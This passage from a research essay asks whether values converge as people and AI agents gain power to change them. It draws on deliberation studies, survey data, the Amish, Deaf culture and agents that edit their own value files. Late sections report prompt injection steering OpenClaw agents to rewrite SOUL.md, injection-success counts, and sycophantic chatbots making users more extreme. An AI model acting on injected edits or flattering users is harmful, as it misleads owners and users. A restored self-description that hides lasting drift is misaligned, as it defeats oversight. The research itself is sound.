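Some research tests these features separately. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only the information changed their views little or not at all, so the discussion itself seems to matter. In Finland, Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund (2019) found that like-minded groups became more extreme when they talked freely, but not when they had a moderator and rules for discussion. This suggests that good procedure can prevent polarization even when everyone starts on the same side.

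Polarization is also less regular than the classic experiments imply. *Deliberative Distortions* notes that any one group may or may not polarize on a given issue, so the test is the pattern across many groups and issues. Its analysis of 21 deliberative polls found no strong or routine tendency for groups to become more extreme or more uniform.

The organisers choose the briefing papers, the experts and the moderators, so they could steer the result. A simple political bias is unlikely, however, because the Dallas participants moved left on immigration but right on the economy, and more than 90 per cent of them strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them. Procedure clearly matters, though. Yudkowsky's CEV imagines people who have "grown up farther together", which is closer to the mixed groups in Dallas. If people instead enhanced themselves in separate communities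 and argued mostly within them, the Colorado study would be the better guide.

### Reasoning skill and unwelcome evidence

Better reasoning might also help people settle disagreements, at least about facts. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a problem that most people get wrong. Participants saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse.

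The correct answer is that people who used the cream were more likely to get worse than those who didn't, because only 75 per cent of users improved, compared with 84 per cent of non-users. The cream looks effective because 223 is much larger than either 75 or 107. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped. For a third and fourth group, the numbers showed whether crime fell or rose in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

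Participants also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason carefully with numbers. In the top tenth of scorers, 75 per cent solved the skin cream problem but only 57 per cent solved the gun problem. Politics explained much of the difference. Liberals were more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives when the data showed the opposite. A politically welcome answer raised the chance of getting it right by about 25 percentage points among less numerate people and about 45 points among the more numerate.

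Kahan and colleagues argue that people use their skill selectively. Suppose a numerate liberal glances at the table and thinks it seems to show that the ban increased crime. She works out the percentages and finds that the ban reduced crime. If her first glance had suggested that the ban worked, she would have stopped there. If this is right, raising everyone's intelligence could make political opponents disagree more about the same evidence.

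Liberals and conservatives may read the evidence differently because people check a result more carefully when it seems implausible to them, and the two groups find different results implausible. This explanation doesn't require loyalty to a political side. If it is right, enhanced people who began with the same factual beliefs would not have this reason to read the evidence differently, even if they wanted different things.

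Kahan and Peters replicated the original finding with 1,596 Americans, and other studies extended it to health care, nuclear power and same-sex marriage in the United States and to climate change in Australia. In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) ran a version of the experiment about immigration and radicalisation with 746 people, most of them British. Political outlook again affected how people read the data, but the most numerate were not more divided than the rest. This is fairly weak evidence against Kahan's result, because the team had planned for 1,600 participants and one of its online tools malfunctioned.

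Later studies provided stronger evidence. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) used a large sample and methods fixed in advance, and did not reproduce the effect. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand's *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023) found no link in a large sample chosen to represent the US population. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists these and other failures to find the effect, and describes the science as "hardly settled".

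The claim that skill makes people more divided therefore looks doubtful. But if numeracy and political bias are unrelated, numerate people are about as biased as everyone else, which gives little reason to hope that intelligence alone would bring opponents together. These studies also compared people who already differed in numeracy, and such people differ in education and much else. No one raised participants' numeracy to see how their politics changed. The experiments also didn't measure how extreme anyone's values were, although people who examined only unwelcome evidence closely would tend to grow more certain of what they already believed.

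### AI mediators and agreeable chatbots

AI systems can now do some of a moderator's work. In 2021, Fishkin's team ran a successor to the Dallas event, this time on climate and energy. The participants met over video, and software managed the discussion. Persuasion reports that the parties again moved closer together.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked small groups of people in the United Kingdom to write down their opinions on a divisive question. A language model drafted a statement that it predicted the whole group would endorse, then revised it in response to the members' criticisms. Members preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were somewhat less divided afterwards. People can agree on a statement because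 it is carefully worded, so the change in their own opinions shows more about their values than their agreement does.

Politeness alone seems to have less effect. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun control and had an AI system suggest more considerate ways to phrase their messages. The conversations improved and people felt better understood, but their opinions about gun control didn't change.

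Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 participants for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (2025). Short political conversations with a flattering chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. When people could choose, they tended to pick the chatbot that agreed with them.

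This experiment comes closer to self-modification than the other discussion experiments because the participants chose what would influence them. It also supports Forethought's suspicion that many people would ask AI advisers to work within their existing outlook. If liberals and conservatives each choose agreeable chatbots, they will probably grow further apart without ever talking to each other. But the conversations were brief, and someone who sought flattery for ten minutes might choose more carefully if the effects were permanent.

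AI systems can also move people toward the other side. Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one of the candidates before the 2024 US presidential election. A chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. Each side's chatbots would narrow the gap between the two sides if they persuaded opponents, but widen it if they talked only to supporters.

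### Power and the values people already have

Enhancement would also let people do more of what they want. Some psychologists think power works partly by removing restraints, so that people's actions depend more on their own values and less on what others expect. Power could then expose existing differences between people's values, as larger budgets did in the first section's example.

Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh tested this idea in *Relationship Orientation as a Moderator of the Effects of Social Power* (2001). They distinguished people who tend to respond to others' needs from people who expect something in return for what they give. In one experiment, each student sat in a professor's chair or a visitor's chair, then divided a set of tasks between themselves and another student who had not yet arrived. Students in the professor's chair who cared about others' needs took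 on more of the long tasks themselves, while the others in that chair left more for the absent student.

Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). They measured people's moral identity, which is how important being moral is to their sense of themselves. In an experiment, students wrote about either a time when they felt powerful or an ordinary day, then took up to 10 points each from a shared pool that would run out if everyone took too much. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points, whether their moral identity was weak or strong. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. This gap appeared even though a short essay is unlikely to have changed anyone's terminal values.

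Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2008) reported that power also weakens conformity. People who felt powerful were less swayed by others' stated opinions, and their behavior in negotiations depended more on their own social value orientation and less on their opponent's reputation. If power generally has this effect, it would weaken the imitation that drew values together in Sandberg and Fabiano's simulation.

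But related experiments have often failed when other laboratories repeated them. Many Labs 3, a 2016 project with more than 3,000 participants at 20 universities and online, tested a claim that remembering a time when they had power makes people worse at taking someone else's point of view, and did not find the effect. In 2015 Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated a well-known study of "power posing" with 200 people. Standing in an expansive posture made them feel more powerful, but it did not change their hormone levels or willingness to take risks.

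These failures do not directly contradict Chen's or DeCelles's results, which concern how power interacts with existing values, but they cast doubt on the methods, especially the assumption that writing a short essay or sitting in a particular chair gives people anything like real power. DeCelles and colleagues also found, in a survey of working adults, that those with more power at work were more likely to act selfishly if their moral identity was weak. The survey is more realistic, but employers do not assign power at random, so power may not have caused the difference. Even if the effect is real, it concerns whether people act on their values. Power could make someone with mild values behave more distinctively without strengthening those values.

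### Sudden wealth

Lotteries distribute real wealth at random among people who buy the same tickets. Daniel Doherty, Alan Gerber and Donald Green (2006) surveyed 342 American lottery winners in *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution*. People who had won more were more opposed to estate taxes and perhaps slightly more opposed to government redistribution, but their broader views about inequality and the role of the state were much the same as those of people who had won less.

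For *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (2014), Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee followed lottery winners in Britain from year to year. After a win, people became more likely to support the Conservatives and less likely to favour equality, and the shift was greater after larger wins. Most of the wins were modest, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of great wealth.

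In both studies, wealth changed people in the same direction, whereas in the power experiments the direction depended on their existing values. Wealth would still divide people if only some of them became rich. Similarly, a group that gained powerful enhancements before everyone else might come to see redistribution differently.

Self-interest could explain much of the change. Someone who now has an estate to leave has a new reason to dislike estate taxes, even if what they want hasn't changed. The results also give little support to the hope that wealth makes people behave more altruistically, though a winner who votes against taxes may still give generously. None of the winners could use the money to change what they cared about. If they could have, the kind of person they already wanted to be would have mattered too, and neither study measured that.

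## Historical evidence from societies and communities

Lottery winners gain little besides money, but over the past century whole societies have gained wealth, schooling and control over their own lives at the same time. Survey researchers have tracked these societies' values for about forty years. These gains are much smaller than the power to rewrite a mind, but they have lasted far longer than any experiment and have reached billions of people.

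### Inglehart's account of modernisation

Since 1981, researchers for the World Values Survey have asked representative samples of adults about religion, family, work, politics and morality. They question different people in each wave, so they can track changes in a country's values but not in an individual's.

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart used the survey to describe two shifts. As countries industrialise, people tend to move from traditional values, such as religious faith and deference to authority, toward secular ones. As work then moves from factories to services and knowledge, people care less about economic and physical security and more about self-expression, which includes personal freedom, tolerance and quality of life. Inglehart argued that this happened because a growing share of people in rich countries had grown up taking survival for granted.

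Part of this shift may reflect satisfied needs rather than a change in terminal values. People who feel safe may give security a lower priority without valuing it any less, just as someone who has just eaten thinks less about food.

In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, Inglehart and Baker (2000) compared 65 societies containing three quarters of the world's population. People in more developed economies tended to be more tolerant, trusting and politically active. But a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or Communist past still influenced a country's values after it had modernised. Members of different religions within a country differed much less than countries did from one another, which Inglehart and Baker attributed to shared schools and mass media.

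Inglehart therefore did not expect rich societies to end up alike. Talhelm (2026), in *Is modernization widening cultural differences?*, points out that Inglehart described them as moving along "parallel trajectories". For example, if one society goes from 2 to 5 on a scale of tolerance while another goes from 5 to 8, both become much more tolerant but remain 3 points apart.

### Divergence between countries since 1981

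Countries' values have grown further apart. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers from 406,185 people in the 76 countries that took part in at least two survey waves between 1981 and 2022. They chose 40 questions about values that had appeared in every wave, converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged them for each country. They then calculated the standard deviation of these averages to measure how much countries differed.

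The spread increased on 27 of the 40 questions, and most on those that set personal freedom against obedience to the group. Between the first wave and the last, it grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94 per cent on prostitution, 61 per cent on euthanasia and 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience. The table compares how Australia and Pakistan changed between their first and last surveys, and how Canada and Hong Kong changed between about 2000 and 2020.

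| Question | Countries | Earlier | Later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children should learn obedience | Australia, Pakistan | 39%, 32% | 18%, 49% | 7 → 31 points |
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia, Pakistan | 0.45, 0.10 | 0.74, 0.15 | 0.35 → 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada, Hong Kong | 0.49, 0.29 | 0.74, 0.44 | 0.20 → 0.30 |
| Children should learn responsibility | Canada, Hong Kong | 53%, 19% | 47%, 52% | 34 → 5 points |

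On obedience, Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions and reversed their order. On divorce and homosexuality, all four populations became more accepting, but those that were already more accepting changed faster. Jackson and Medvedev use the last row to illustrate how growing wealth can affect regions differently, and Talhelm uses it to illustrate divergence. In that row, opinion in Canada and Hong Kong moved in opposite directions, but the gap between them almost closed, so they converged by distance.

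The survey has added many countries since 1981, and a more varied sample would look more spread out even if no country had changed. One of Jackson and Medvedev's analyses had only 11 countries in the first wave and 52 in the last, so they repeated the test with 33 countries that had answered in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s. These countries were further from the global median in both later decades than in the 1990s, but their distance from it did not change significantly between the 2000s and the 2010s. The divergence seems real, though it has slowed, and its direction is more certain than the large percentages.

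Disagreement within countries showed no general trend, but countries whose citizens agreed with one another tended to differ most from the rest of the world. Most Swedes and Norwegians accept divorce and abortion, while people in China and Ghana have come to agree on other values. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because if 95 per cent of a country's people say yes to a question, they hardly disagree with one another, and their average is bound to be far from that of a country where half say yes.

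Jackson and Medvedev also conclude that neighbouring countries' values have become more alike, because geographic closeness predicted similar values more strongly over time. The standardised effect rose from 0.16 in the first wave to 0.35 in the seventh. It could also have risen if the values of distant countries diverged while neighbours remained as similar as before.

Research on Europe gives more direct support. Talhelm cites a study which found that the values of European Union members converged between 1992 and 2011 while diverging from those of other European countries. *Clashing Values* (Akaliyski and Welzel, 2020) links Europe's growing divide to identities shared across nations and to geopolitical rivalry. Membership may not have caused all of the convergence, because countries must meet political conditions before joining, and those that want to join may already be changing.

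### One direction at different speeds

Inglehart's account and the finding of divergence can both be right, because societies can move in the same direction at different speeds. *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* (Kaasa and Minkov, 2020) compared 18 countries in the late 1990s and the early 2010s and found a general shift toward values typical of rich Western countries. The countries converged on the qualities parents want in their children, diverged on moral questions such as abortion and divorce, and stayed about as far apart as before on the importance of religion, work, family, friends and leisure.

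Kaasa and Minkov's result on children's qualities conflicts with Jackson and Medvedev's result on obedience. The studies covered different countries and periods, which may explain the conflict. The conflict also means that a claim about "values" in general can depend on which questions researchers ask.

Divergence of this kind could be temporary. Suppose acceptance of divorce follows the same S-shaped curve everywhere, 1/(1 + e^(−0.1(t − m))), where t is the year and m is the year when half the population accepts it. One country reaches the halfway point in year 50 and another in year 80. In year 20, about 5 per cent accept divorce in the first country and almost nobody does in the second. The figures are 82 and 18 per cent in year 65, and over 99 and 95 per cent in year 110. Surveys of both countries between years 20 and 65 would show rapid divergence, although the populations would eventually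 agree.

We would expect a slowdown like the recent one near the top of such a curve. But on the seven questions that diverged most, average opinion in Asia and Africa hardly moved over the whole period, and on obedience Pakistan moved in the opposite direction. The rich Gulf states are also hard to explain, since wealth has not made them less religious. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that these countries may not have been rich for long enough, or that Islam may have become an important part of an identity that distinguishes them from the West. If the second explanation is right, values may not converge later.

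Differences in population growth can also offset changes in people's values. *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism* (2026) covers 78 countries and finds that beliefs about gender roles became more egalitarian in most of them between 1995 and 2022. The global average largely stagnated, at least partly because less egalitarian countries grew faster. For example, suppose two countries with 100 people each score 8 and 4 for egalitarianism, so the average person scores 6. If both scores rise by half a point while the second country's population doubles, the average falls to about 5.8. Shulman and Hanson expect this kind of selection among emulations, though it is much slower in humans because human generations are long.

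Newer surveys may show whether the slowdown has lasted. The eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 and is due to finish in 2026. According to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*, the first country in the study's new wave began fieldwork in December 2025, with others following during 2026.

### Whether wealth brings out existing differences

Talhelm compares modernisation to water on a seed. People use the resources they gain to pursue what they already valued, so societies that start with different values grow further apart. The historian Fernand Braudel similarly wrote in 1969 that medieval poverty left civilisations very little room to differ. In the first section's example of shared budgets, two groups with identical spending drew apart as they grew richer, and the same could happen to countries.

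Jackson and Medvedev's data give some support to this. Of the five national characteristics they tested, which included inequality and political rights, only income per person predicted how unusual a country's values were. This link held among European countries but was not significant in Asia or Africa. If wealth simply brought out the values a country already had, the values of rich Asian countries should also have become more unusual.

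Talhelm also cites a study of 80,000 people in 76 countries, in which men and women in richer countries differed more in traits such as patience, altruism and willingness to take risks. This fits his idea, but the study compared countries at a single point in time, so it can't show that growing wealth widened the differences.

Talhelm's own test uses China, where rice farming required villages to share water and labour, and wheat farming did not. Rice and wheat provinces had similar incomes in 1982, and both were much richer by 2020. Over that time, the correlation between a province's history of rice farming and its collectivism rose from 0.18 to 0.38. Comparing provinces avoids many of the differences between countries, but China has only about thirty provinces, so the rise could be chance. Talhelm also measures collectivism by living arrangements and similar census figures, although he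 expects the seed model to apply mainly to attitudes. He predicts elsewhere that modernisation will make such behaviour more alike, because money lets people live alone or leave a marriage.

The causes are also hard to separate because wealth, education, technology, city life and foreign contact usually arrive together. Hong Kong doubled its income per person between 2000 and 2020, but it had also passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997. Governments may promote traditional values to strengthen a national identity. People may also move to places where others share their outlook, and this migration makes regions differ more without anyone changing their mind. Talhelm suggests using natural experiments such as a Norwegian reform that raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, so that children born a few days apart grew up in the same economy with different amounts of education.

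No such experiment exists for the whole world. Jackson and Medvedev acknowledge that their result may be specific to the decades after decolonisation and the end of the Cold War. Nobody can rerun those decades with a different Cold War winner, and even full convergence over forty years would be weak evidence about whether people would agree after far longer reflection.

### The Amish

National surveys seldom show whether people chose the changes they went through. The Amish, a Christian people who live mostly in the United States, choose deliberately which changes to accept. According to Elizabethtown College, their rules, called the Ordnung, are mostly unwritten and vary between church districts. The rules forbid Old Order Amish to own cars, televisions, radios or personal computers, to use electricity from public lines, or to attend high school. They are based on a principle of separation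 from the world, so the Amish judge new technology by values they already have, much as the realistic agent judges a proposed edit.

Amish groups have nevertheless disagreed about where to draw the line, and some have split. Amish America's *New Order Amish vs. Old Order* explains that many New Order Amish allow air travel, and that their buggies may have rubber tyres. They hold Sunday school, print pamphlets about their beliefs and may travel abroad as missionaries. But they prohibit alcohol and tobacco and are stricter than the Old Order about how young people spend their time. They have become more like their non-Amish neighbours in technology but less like them in some personal habits, so a single measure of how much the two groups differ would miss part of the change.

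The New Order also keeps a smaller share of its young people than the Old Order does. If families in both groups are about the same size, the Old Order will grow faster, so selection could make the Amish as a whole stricter even if no individual changed.

People also sort themselves by leaving. According to the online encyclopedia EncycloReader, the Amish join the church through adult baptism, usually between the ages of 16 and 23. Those who dislike the rules can decline baptism, so adult members agree partly because of who remains.

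The last Amish congregation in Europe merged with a Mennonite one in 1937, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Amish Timeline*. In the United States, farmland became scarcer and more expensive after the Second World War. Some communities turned to factory work, others started businesses, and others moved to places with more land.

In *The Cultivation of the Soil as a Moral Directive*, Ericksen, Ericksen and Hostetler (1980) argued that Old Order Amish culture lasted largely because families could set their children up on farms. The community kept growing as members moved into other work, reaching about 405,000 people in the United States by 2024, which suggests that farms were not essential to its survival. This growth does not show whether Amish people who run businesses still want the same things as their farming grandparents.

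The Amish case shows that a group can live beside a much richer society for generations and refuse most of what it offers. But the group's ability to do this depends on that society's tolerance. In 1972, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish children to stay in school after the eighth grade. Under the competition Shulman describes, neighbours who accepted every useful change might not leave alone a group that changed more slowly.

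### Deaf people and cochlear implants

A cochlear implant converts sound into electrical signals that stimulate the auditory nerve. Many people who identify as Deaf, with a capital D to refer to a culture with its own sign languages, do not regard deafness as something to cure. The dispute over implants is therefore closer than the Amish case to a dispute about altering people.

In 1985, US regulators approved a cochlear implant for adults who had lost their hearing after learning to speak, and in 1990 they approved it for children aged two and over. The National Association of the Deaf, the largest organisation of deaf Americans, deplored the approval for children in *Cochlear Implants in Children* (1991). It called implants for children experimental and complained that regulators had not formally consulted deaf people. The Daily Cardinal's *Deaf versus deaf* (2019) describes fears at the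 time that a fully effective implant would end the need for sign language and amount to cultural genocide.

People's responses to cochlear implants depended largely on the lives they already had. Gallaudet University's *History Through Deaf Eyes* says that implants were generally welcomed by people who became deaf later in life, for whom hearing was a return to normal. The conflict was over children, who could not choose for themselves. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and *Children with cochlear implants* (Christiansen and Leigh, 2004) notes that many of these parents had little experience of deafness before learning that their child was deaf. People outside the Deaf community therefore made the decisions that shaped its next generation.

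Parents widely accepted cochlear implants, and Deaf organisations adapted. The Canadian Association of the Deaf, which describes surgery on deaf infants as widespread, does not object to adults choosing implants. It focuses on making sure that children with implants can still learn sign language. The American association now says it respects parents' choices. These policy changes may be due as much to the spread of implants as to any change in what Deaf people value.

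The response to gene therapy, a newer technology, suggests that the underlying value has lasted. In *Standing Our Ground* (2026), the National Association of the Deaf accepts gene therapy for life-threatening conditions but "firmly opposes its use to alter hearing status". It describes being Deaf as a form of human diversity and asks for funding for language access, education and employment. One reason it opposes gene therapy more firmly than implants may be that a child who takes off the outer part of an implant is still deaf, while successful gene therapy would remove the deafness itself.

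It is hard to say whether implants have made the signing community smaller, because they arrived when many deaf children were already moving from special schools, where sign languages had often passed from child to child, into ordinary ones. But the community is more vulnerable than the Amish to other people's choices. The Amish replace themselves by raising large families, while Deaf culture has always drawn most of its members from hearing families. If parents could select their children's values, any group that recruits most of its members from outside would be similarly vulnerable.

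Neither a cochlear implant nor a ban on cars directly changes what anyone wants for its own sake. A child who gains hearing from an implant may make different friends and come to want different things, but this happens over years, through experiences the child takes part in. A direct edit of values would skip that process, so we can't learn from these cases how people would respond to one. The cases do suggest that some people would refuse such an edit on behalf of a whole group as well as for themselves.

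### The end of Mormon polygamy

The Amish and Deaf organisations were mostly free to keep their values, but the Mormon Church officially gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the federal government. Congress had outlawed the practice in 1862, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1879. Federal courts then sent hundreds of Mormon men to prison, and an 1887 act dissolved the Church as a legal corporation and let the government seize much of its property.

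In an 1890 declaration, Wilford Woodruff advised church members not to enter into any marriage forbidden by law. He later explained that God had shown him what would happen if they continued to practice polygamy, including the loss of their temples and the imprisonment of their leaders. He gave them a strong reason to stop without telling them that polygamy was wrong.

Many Latter-day Saints probably still accepted plural marriage for some years after their Church officially renounced it in 1890. Some leaders secretly approved new plural marriages, and many existing families stayed together. In 1904 the Church's president, Joseph F. Smith, issued a second declaration threatening anyone who entered a new plural marriage with excommunication. Anyone judging by the official rule alone would have dated the change in values too early. Behaviour was also a poor guide to when values had shifted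 in Sandberg and Fabiano's simulation.

Private values eventually changed too. When the Pew Research Center surveyed American Mormons in 2011, 86 per cent said that polygamy was morally wrong. No comparable survey exists from the nineteenth century, so nobody can measure how far or how quickly opinion changed. The people who disapproved in 2011 were not the ones who had given up polygamy. Most had grown up in a church that expelled polygamists, and had never had to change their minds. The case is therefore good evidence that pressure can change a community's values over several generations, but much weaker evidence that it changes the values of an adult who already has firm ones.

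The Church also became more uniform because dissenters left or were expelled. Some believers concluded that its leaders had abandoned a divine command, and during the twentieth century they formed separate fundamentalist churches that still practise polygamy. Most Mormons moved much closer to other Americans on marriage, while the small groups that kept polygamy became isolated from both.

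## Experiments with AI agents that can rewrite their own values

Some AI agents can rewrite a statement of their values in seconds. These agents are language models that can run programs, edit files and work through a task without a person approving each step. Developers usually give an agent a file of standing instructions, which it reads at the start of every session, and some developers let the agent edit that file. Letting agents do this is the closest anyone has come to testing minds that rewrite their own values, although an edit changes only what the model reads, not the model itself.

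### Schwartz's theory and the value statements

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short value statements and measured how the statements affected the agents' work. They based the statements on a theory of human values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992, along with tests in 20 countries. Schwartz identifies ten values, which he treats as broad goals that apply across many situations. He arranges them in a circle, like the ring of social value orientations, so that neighbouring values are easy to pursue together and opposite ones tend to conflict. Someone who seeks novelty, for example, will often have to give up some security.

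The values form four groups in two opposing pairs. Openness to change opposes conservation, and self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence. The table lists the values in each group and summarises the matching statement. It leaves out hedonism, which lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

| Group | Schwartz's values | What the statement asked of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Prefer a bold rewrite to a safe adjustment, and never treat the work as finished |
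| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Take the smallest well-tested step, and stop once the problem is solved |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Beat the record that others have set, and keep control of the tools that beat it |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Write code that other people can follow, and take only a fair share of a shared machine |

Each statement was about 135 words long. In one of two control groups, the file said only that the agent had no inherent values. In the other, it contained a placebo of similar length describing a fondness for birdsong, muted colours and late afternoon light, to check whether any text of that length would change the results.

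### Fixed values and editable values

Every agent in the main experiment ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and tried to improve a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each. Between sessions, the agent kept only what it had saved in its files. In each session it had to choose the one change that best advanced its values, test it and save it. Liang and colleagues repeated this ten times for each statement on each of six tasks, then scored the programs on cases the agents had not seen.

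The statements made the most difference on a problem from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The program has to draw a polygon that encloses as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. Each of the ten openness runs outscored all ten conservation runs. All the conservation agents ended with programs that searched column by column, while all the openness agents switched to more flexible methods. Programs written under different values started out similar and became less alike as the sessions went on.

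Values mattered more when the agents had more freedom. In the number game 2048, the six groups' average scores spanned 1.81 standard deviations when the agents could rewrite the whole program, but only 0.70 when they could only tune an existing one.

On the fish problem alone, Liang and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents could edit their value statements in every session.

| Starting values | Average score, values fixed | Average score, values editable | Change |
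|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 | −14,685 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 | −11,346 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 | +2,155 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 542,313 | −7,303 |
| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 | −5,945 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 | +25,307 |
| Highest minus lowest | 60,383 | 20,391 | |

When agents could edit their values, the range of points across the groups shrank to about a third of its former size, though openness still came first and conservation last. Nearly all of the narrowing came from those two groups. The other four spanned 12,735 points with fixed values and 11,581 with editable ones.

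Only the fall in openness and the rise in conservation were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.009 and 0.045. But because there were six comparisons, the strictest common correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, which neither result meets. In a preliminary reading, most of the edited statements had become highly specific to the task, and they tended to grow to several times their original length.

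### What the narrower range means

Liang and colleagues measured how well the agents' programs scored, which is a poor guide to how far apart their values were. With fixed values, agents with praise for birdsong in their file scored within about 600 points of agents described in theirs as having no values. Self-enhancement and self-transcendence are opposites in Schwartz's theory, yet the scores of agents with these values differed by only about a fifth of the full range. Groups with very different value statements can get similar scores, so scores moving closer together does not necessarily mean that values have converged.

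The changes in the statements themselves are more informative. But advice about how to do a task is a set of instrumental values, so the agents' files may have grown more similar while still containing the original priorities.

Pressure to do well on the same score probably explains part of the result. The agents could test their programs on practice cases. The conservation statement favoured small steps and stopping early, which worked badly on this problem, so those agents had a reason to loosen it. But agents that edited their values only to score higher would have kept the most successful statement, and the openness agents did worse after editing theirs. The average score across all six groups also fell slightly, from about 548,000 to 546,000.

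Openness may have fallen because of how the edited statements were worded. In a separate test, Liang and colleagues rewrote the openness statement as rules, as outcomes to maximise and as traits of character, while keeping its priorities. The new versions were about 40 words longer and scored 559,659, 561,063 and 566,676. Rewording alone could therefore account for most of the points openness lost through self-editing. This explanation works less well for conservation, because the best of its three rewrites scored only 524,396.

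The agents' shared model is another likely cause. If editing weakened the original statements, the agents would have fallen back on the model's own habits. Without any stated values, the model earned about 550,000 points. Both the openness and the conservation agents moved toward that figure, though regression to the mean could also explain this. Groups of people have no single underlying mind to fall back on, though they do share much of their psychology.

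The conservation agents did not behave like the realistic agent in the formal models, which protects its goals. Their statement told them to treat their objective as fixed and never redirect it. An agent that followed this strictly had good reason to leave the statement unchanged, yet these agents' scores changed more than any other agents' did. They may have only added advice to the statement, or they may have treated it as instructions for a job rather than something to protect.

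Each agent also worked alone, so it could not copy other agents' values, bargain with them or compete with them for resources. The experiment therefore leaves out most of what would make a group's values converge or diverge.

### Identity files in everyday use

Outside the laboratory, many people run agents that can edit a description of their own character. OpenClaw, an open-source system released in November 2025, stores this description in a file called SOUL.md. The agent loads this file whenever it starts up, along with MEMORY.md, a condensed history that the agent often writes itself (Lewis, 2026, *Autoreflection*). Any language model can use the same files, so an owner could keep an agent's "soul" and replace the model that reads it.

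Lewis notes that an outsider can steer an agent into rewriting its SOUL.md file by prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The resulting edit looks the same as deliberate self-modification but is closer to a stranger changing the agent's values.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how readily agents edit their SOUL.md files after meeting other agents. OpenClaw agents running on four models used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, for 48 hours. Their files started at one of three levels of caution, from lowest to highest: open engagement and unconditional trust, cooperation with limited checking, or security first with compulsory checking.

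How much agents rewrote their files depended heavily on the model. MiniMax-M2.1 was especially active, while less capable models read the posts and left their files alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents may need a certain level of ability before social exposure can change their values. Four models are too few to establish this, since they came from three developers and differed in much besides ability. The study also measured change by counting changed lines, which is unreliable because an agent can rewrite many lines without changing what it values, or reverse a value by adding the word "not".

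The starting file mattered too. Agents that began with little or moderate caution behaved much alike, but those with the most cautious file strongly tended to keep it unchanged. If people were similar, groups that began strongly committed to caution would change least, and whether other groups moved toward them would depend on what those groups encountered. On Moltbook, posts about safety or attacks made up 38 per cent of the 100 most popular, which Liu and colleagues attribute to human interference, and the agents that edited their files became more wary. The two kinds of agent would then have converged on caution, but the trusting agents, being open to change, could have moved further from the cautious ones if the popular posts had praised recklessness.

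The researchers then gave all four models the file that MiniMax-M2.1 had edited, starting from the middle level, and tested each model against 30 prompt-injection attacks before and after. The number of successful attacks fell from 16 to 10 for the most vulnerable model, from 7 to 4 and from 11 to 10 for two others, and from 1 to 0 for MiniMax-M2.1 itself. The gap between the most and least vulnerable models narrowed from 15 attacks to 10. Copying one agent's self-edited file to the others made them more like that agent, but the underlying models still accounted for most of the difference.

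### Restoring an old self-description

If people could edit their values, some would want to be able to undo an edit. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested a simple version of this with an agent whose self-description called for careful answers that acknowledged uncertainty. The edited description called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. Some agents with the edited description interacted with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and chose which of these exchanges to remember. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories.

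A second language model scored the agents' answers to five difficult workplace questions, such as whether to install a security fix before all the data were available.

| Agent | Decisiveness | Match with its current description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

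The edit had raised decisiveness by 5 points, and 3.4 of them, about two thirds, remained after the original description was restored. Anyone who read only the agent's description of itself would have concluded that the agent was back to normal.

The experiment does not show that the edit caused the lasting change, because it had no comparison agent that kept the careful description and dealt with the same impatient users. Such an agent might have become just as decisive, because the users rewarded decisiveness whatever the description said.

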